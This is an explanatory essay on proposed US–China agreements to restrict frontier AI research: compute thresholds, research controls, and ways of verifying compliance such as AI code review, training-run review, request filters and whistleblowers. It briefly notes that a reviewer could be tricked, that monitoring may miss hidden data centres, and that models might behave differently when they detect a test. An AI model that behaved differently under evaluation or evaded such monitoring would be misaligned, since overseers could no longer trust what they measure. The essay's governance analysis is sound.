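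The United States left the deal in 2018, and in September 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing the limits on centrifuge research. By the time talks to revive the deal began in 2021, Iran had operated advanced centrifuges in numbers that the timetable would not have allowed until years later. Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was gaining knowledge irreversibly. Iran could dismantle centrifuges and ship uranium abroad, as it had done after 2015, but its engineers could not unlearn what they had learned. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites, and Israel killed several nuclear scientists, but even such attacks cannot reliably erase experience that many engineers share.

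A limit on research works only while states comply with it. The parties can demand that a state scrap any chips it holds above a cap, but a state that exceeds a limit on research for two years keeps the advantage after it returns to compliance. The original terms then no longer produce the original balance.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper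 one.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
- methods of training outside monitored facilities or of evading the thresholds;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Restricted research would fall into two categories: *controlled* research, which governments would monitor, and *prohibited* research, which they would ban. States also could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. This would prevent a company from splitting a project between a researcher in one country and chips in another.

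A new international body would include a Research Controls division to decide which work belonged in each category and to answer researchers' questions. If delay posed a security risk, the body's director-general could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could block a lasting ban on a powerful method that its own laboratories discovered and the rules did not cover. Because the boundary has to change as the science does, the agreement would need the continued consent of both governments.

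### Why limits on chips would not be enough

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a halt would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the same capability would need only 1/27 of the computing after three years. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²², and the largest unmonitored group of chips from 16 H100s to less than one. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which the draft's commentary calls morally undesirable even if possible.

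Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Steady progress would give the parties warning that their ceiling was becoming too high, but a single discovery might not. Researchers could also find a workable alternative to deep learning, which might need few specialised chips.

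Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken this argument a little, because efficiency might improve more slowly under a low ceiling on training. But it would probably still improve, and even slow improvement would eventually undermine a halt meant to last for decades.

### How states might verify a ban

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with good security and hidden data centres. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, though he expects such companies to generally obey the law. Academics or other small groups might continue for ideological reasons, but would probably make slow progress unless they discovered a new approach. Inspectors know where the companies are and can monitor them, but they would first have to find out that a secret project existed.

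Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks those in each group by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Resident auditors, registration of research plans |
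| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Monitoring requests to AI models |
| Preventing the spread of know-how | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 methods, including all of the last group, prevent violations but don't detect them. Of the rest, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against covert projects, and automated monitoring the best way to check declared organisations. Intelligence agencies could start immediately, but several of the methods for monitoring chips need years of research.

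Search warrants could also help, because researchers tend to write down their ideas and results. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. But no country has used this power, which suggests that governments hesitate to make such an accusation even when the rules favour them. The 2025 draft is weaker on this point because it allows vetoes.

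### Reviewing code, training runs and requests

Under AI code review, a company would declare that its work is close to restricted research, then give an AI system access to its code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would check new material against the rules and usually report nothing. If it found, for example, a new training algorithm, it would send inspectors a short description of the problem without the code, and they would decide whether to investigate. Engineers already use similar tools to look for bugs and security flaws.

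Inspectors would need to know that the system had reviewed everything it should have, and that nobody could trick it. A signed, tamper-evident record of the company's code, which Scher suggests for later audits, would help with the first problem. The second problem is harder to solve between rivals. A Chinese company would be reluctant to let an American model read its code, and American inspectors would have little reason to trust a Chinese model. The two governments might have to build and test a reviewer together, or each accept reports from two reviewers.

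The review of training runs comes at a later stage. The owner of a monitored data centre would submit the code for a planned run. Reviewers, probably using software, would identify the methods in it and compare them with those already known. Under the 2025 draft, runs above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list. If the code contained a method that was not on the list, inspectors would stop the run and ask where the method came from, because it might be the result of forbidden research.

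With this check, inspectors do not need to find the research. A secret group that discovered a better method on a few hidden chips would gain little if it could not use the method in any large data centre. The check would fail against a state that also had a large hidden data centre, and a reviewer might not recognise every new method. The check is also less suited to improvements in training data.

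Inspectors could also monitor what people and programs ask AI models to do. Automated filters would look for requests to design algorithms or write code for forbidden experiments. Many AI companies already use such filters to catch other kinds of misuse, so adding forbidden AI research would be fairly easy. Scher thinks it would be much harder for a company to prove to outsiders that its filters covered everything. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so the filters would have to cover almost all chips.

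### Small experiments and hidden data centres

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimated that about half the innovations in two leading models needed no more than eight H100s. The draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. However, a group that wanted to advance the frontier would eventually have to test its ideas at large scale, which would take more chips and make the group easier to detect. Similarly, under the ABM Treaty, only the later stages of work were visible.

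How much later depends on how large a data centre has to be before a rival can find it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A project could therefore grow well beyond the 16-chip limit and might still go undetected.

Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Today a covert project needs experts as well as chips, and the experts may reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a hidden data centre could run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Whistleblowers and interviews would then be much less useful. The longer governments wait, the more verification would depend on finding chips.

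Scher also expects a legal prohibition to discourage most people before inspectors are needed, because companies and individuals usually obey the law and investors would withdraw their money. He guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

A rough calculation shows what the guess would mean. Suppose that efficiency now triples each year and that its logarithm grows at a rate proportional to research effort. With 10% of the effort, efficiency would grow by about 12% a year, and with 1% by about 1%. At the 12% rate, ten years of illegal research would achieve as much as one year does now. The true rate could be higher. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so a tenth of them might produce more than a tenth of the progress.

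The guess also concerns total research effort, whereas a rival would care who was still doing the research. If one country had all the remaining 10% and none of its methods leaked, it would get about 1.7 times as much from each chip after five years. A law that deters companies and academics does not deter a government that has decided to break its own promise in secret.

### Freedom, surveillance and safety research

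Restrictions on publishing and teaching would affect what people may say as well as what they may build. A US precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

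Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions would be narrow and that scientists sometimes accept limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But they chose those limits themselves and relaxed many of them within a few years, as they learned more about the risks. The AI restrictions could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues admit that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Millions of people have learned the basics of AI, far more than ever worked on nuclear weapons, so the effect on ordinary research would be harder to contain.

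Verification could also require a lot of surveillance. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, phone-free offices, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression. Automated review would reduce how much human inspectors read, but not how much the system collects.

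Scher and colleagues argue that the surveillance proposed in their 2025 draft would endanger freedom less than a superintelligence controlled by a company, which might give as few as one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. This defence is reasonable if one expects superintelligence soon and thinks a halt would prevent it. It would not justify the same surveillance under a parity agreement, which would let both states keep developing AI.

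One objection is that limits on research could also slow safety work, because safety and capability often advance together. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A strict rule against better training methods might have prohibited it. Some researchers also hope to use more capable AI to automate work on *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a halt would deny them those systems.

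Scher and colleagues doubt that early automated researchers could solve the alignment problem, or that people could trust them to try. They argue that a halt would give human researchers more time, and they suggest a long record of success in alignment research as one condition for ending the halt. Safety researchers could continue to study existing models, and the Research Controls division could put some borderline work in the monitored category. That would save part of this research, but officials would decide which experiments might make AI safer. Scher concedes that badly drafted restrictions could damage legitimate research.

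### From a ban to a ratio

If both states agree to halt a certain kind of research, they have to define that kind but don't have to measure how much of it each side does. If they agree to do equal amounts, they also need a unit of measurement and a total for each side. Inspectors who find a single forbidden experiment can prove that a state has broken a ban, but they couldn't tell from that experiment whether it had broken an agreed ratio unless they also knew the state's total.

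In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an equal limit for experiments without measuring research as a whole. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited each underground nuclear test to the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. It did not limit the number of tests, so the side that tested more often could learn more. Even the force of a test was hard to measure. In the 1980s, the United States relied on earthquake sensors to accuse the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists replied that Soviet tests looked larger than they were because seismic waves travelled more efficiently through the rock beneath the Soviet test site than beneath the one in Nevada. The two countries agreed on better measurements before they ratified the treaty in 1990.

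An equivalent rule for AI might limit the operations used in any one experiment, or the total used for experiments in a year. The annual total would come closer to measuring research, but inspectors would have to distinguish experiments from training commercial models, and developers could classify the same run either way. An operation used in a pointless experiment would count as much as one used to discover something as important as the Transformer. Researchers who could learn from smaller experiments would learn more from the same allowance.

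The United States and China could instead adopt a timetable like the one in Iran's nuclear deal, under which both could move to larger training runs on the same dates. Inspectors would only have to check the size of each run, and neither side would have to reveal how many researchers it employed. But Iran accepted one-sided limits in return for relief from sanctions. A timetable that bound both countries would still favour whichever side learned more at each step.

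Several of Scher's mechanisms would also work differently under parity than under a halt. An unfamiliar method in a training run suggests a violation during a halt, but under parity it may be the legal result of good research, and examining it could expose a trade secret. Someone who fears superintelligence has a strong reason to report a secret project during a halt, but fewer people would risk their careers to reveal that their own country had exceeded its share of permitted experiments. Parity would also lack the legal prohibition that might discourage 90% or more of the research effort.

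Scher proposes testing models for unexplained improvements as a way to detect forbidden research. Such tests might be more useful under parity. If inspectors knew how much computing each state had used to train its models, they could use them to estimate which state got more from its chips. But they would need access to the models, which might behave differently when they detected a test. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict what a given amount of training should produce.

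A parity agreement could still ban research that would make its hardware count unreliable. The ABM Treaty allowed each side the same number of interceptors and banned the testing of mobile systems, whose numbers would have been hard to verify. Similarly, the United States and China could agree on a ratio of chips and ban work on training methods designed to escape monitoring. The 2025 draft already restricts such work. The two states would not have to measure or equalize this research, because both would be barred from it.
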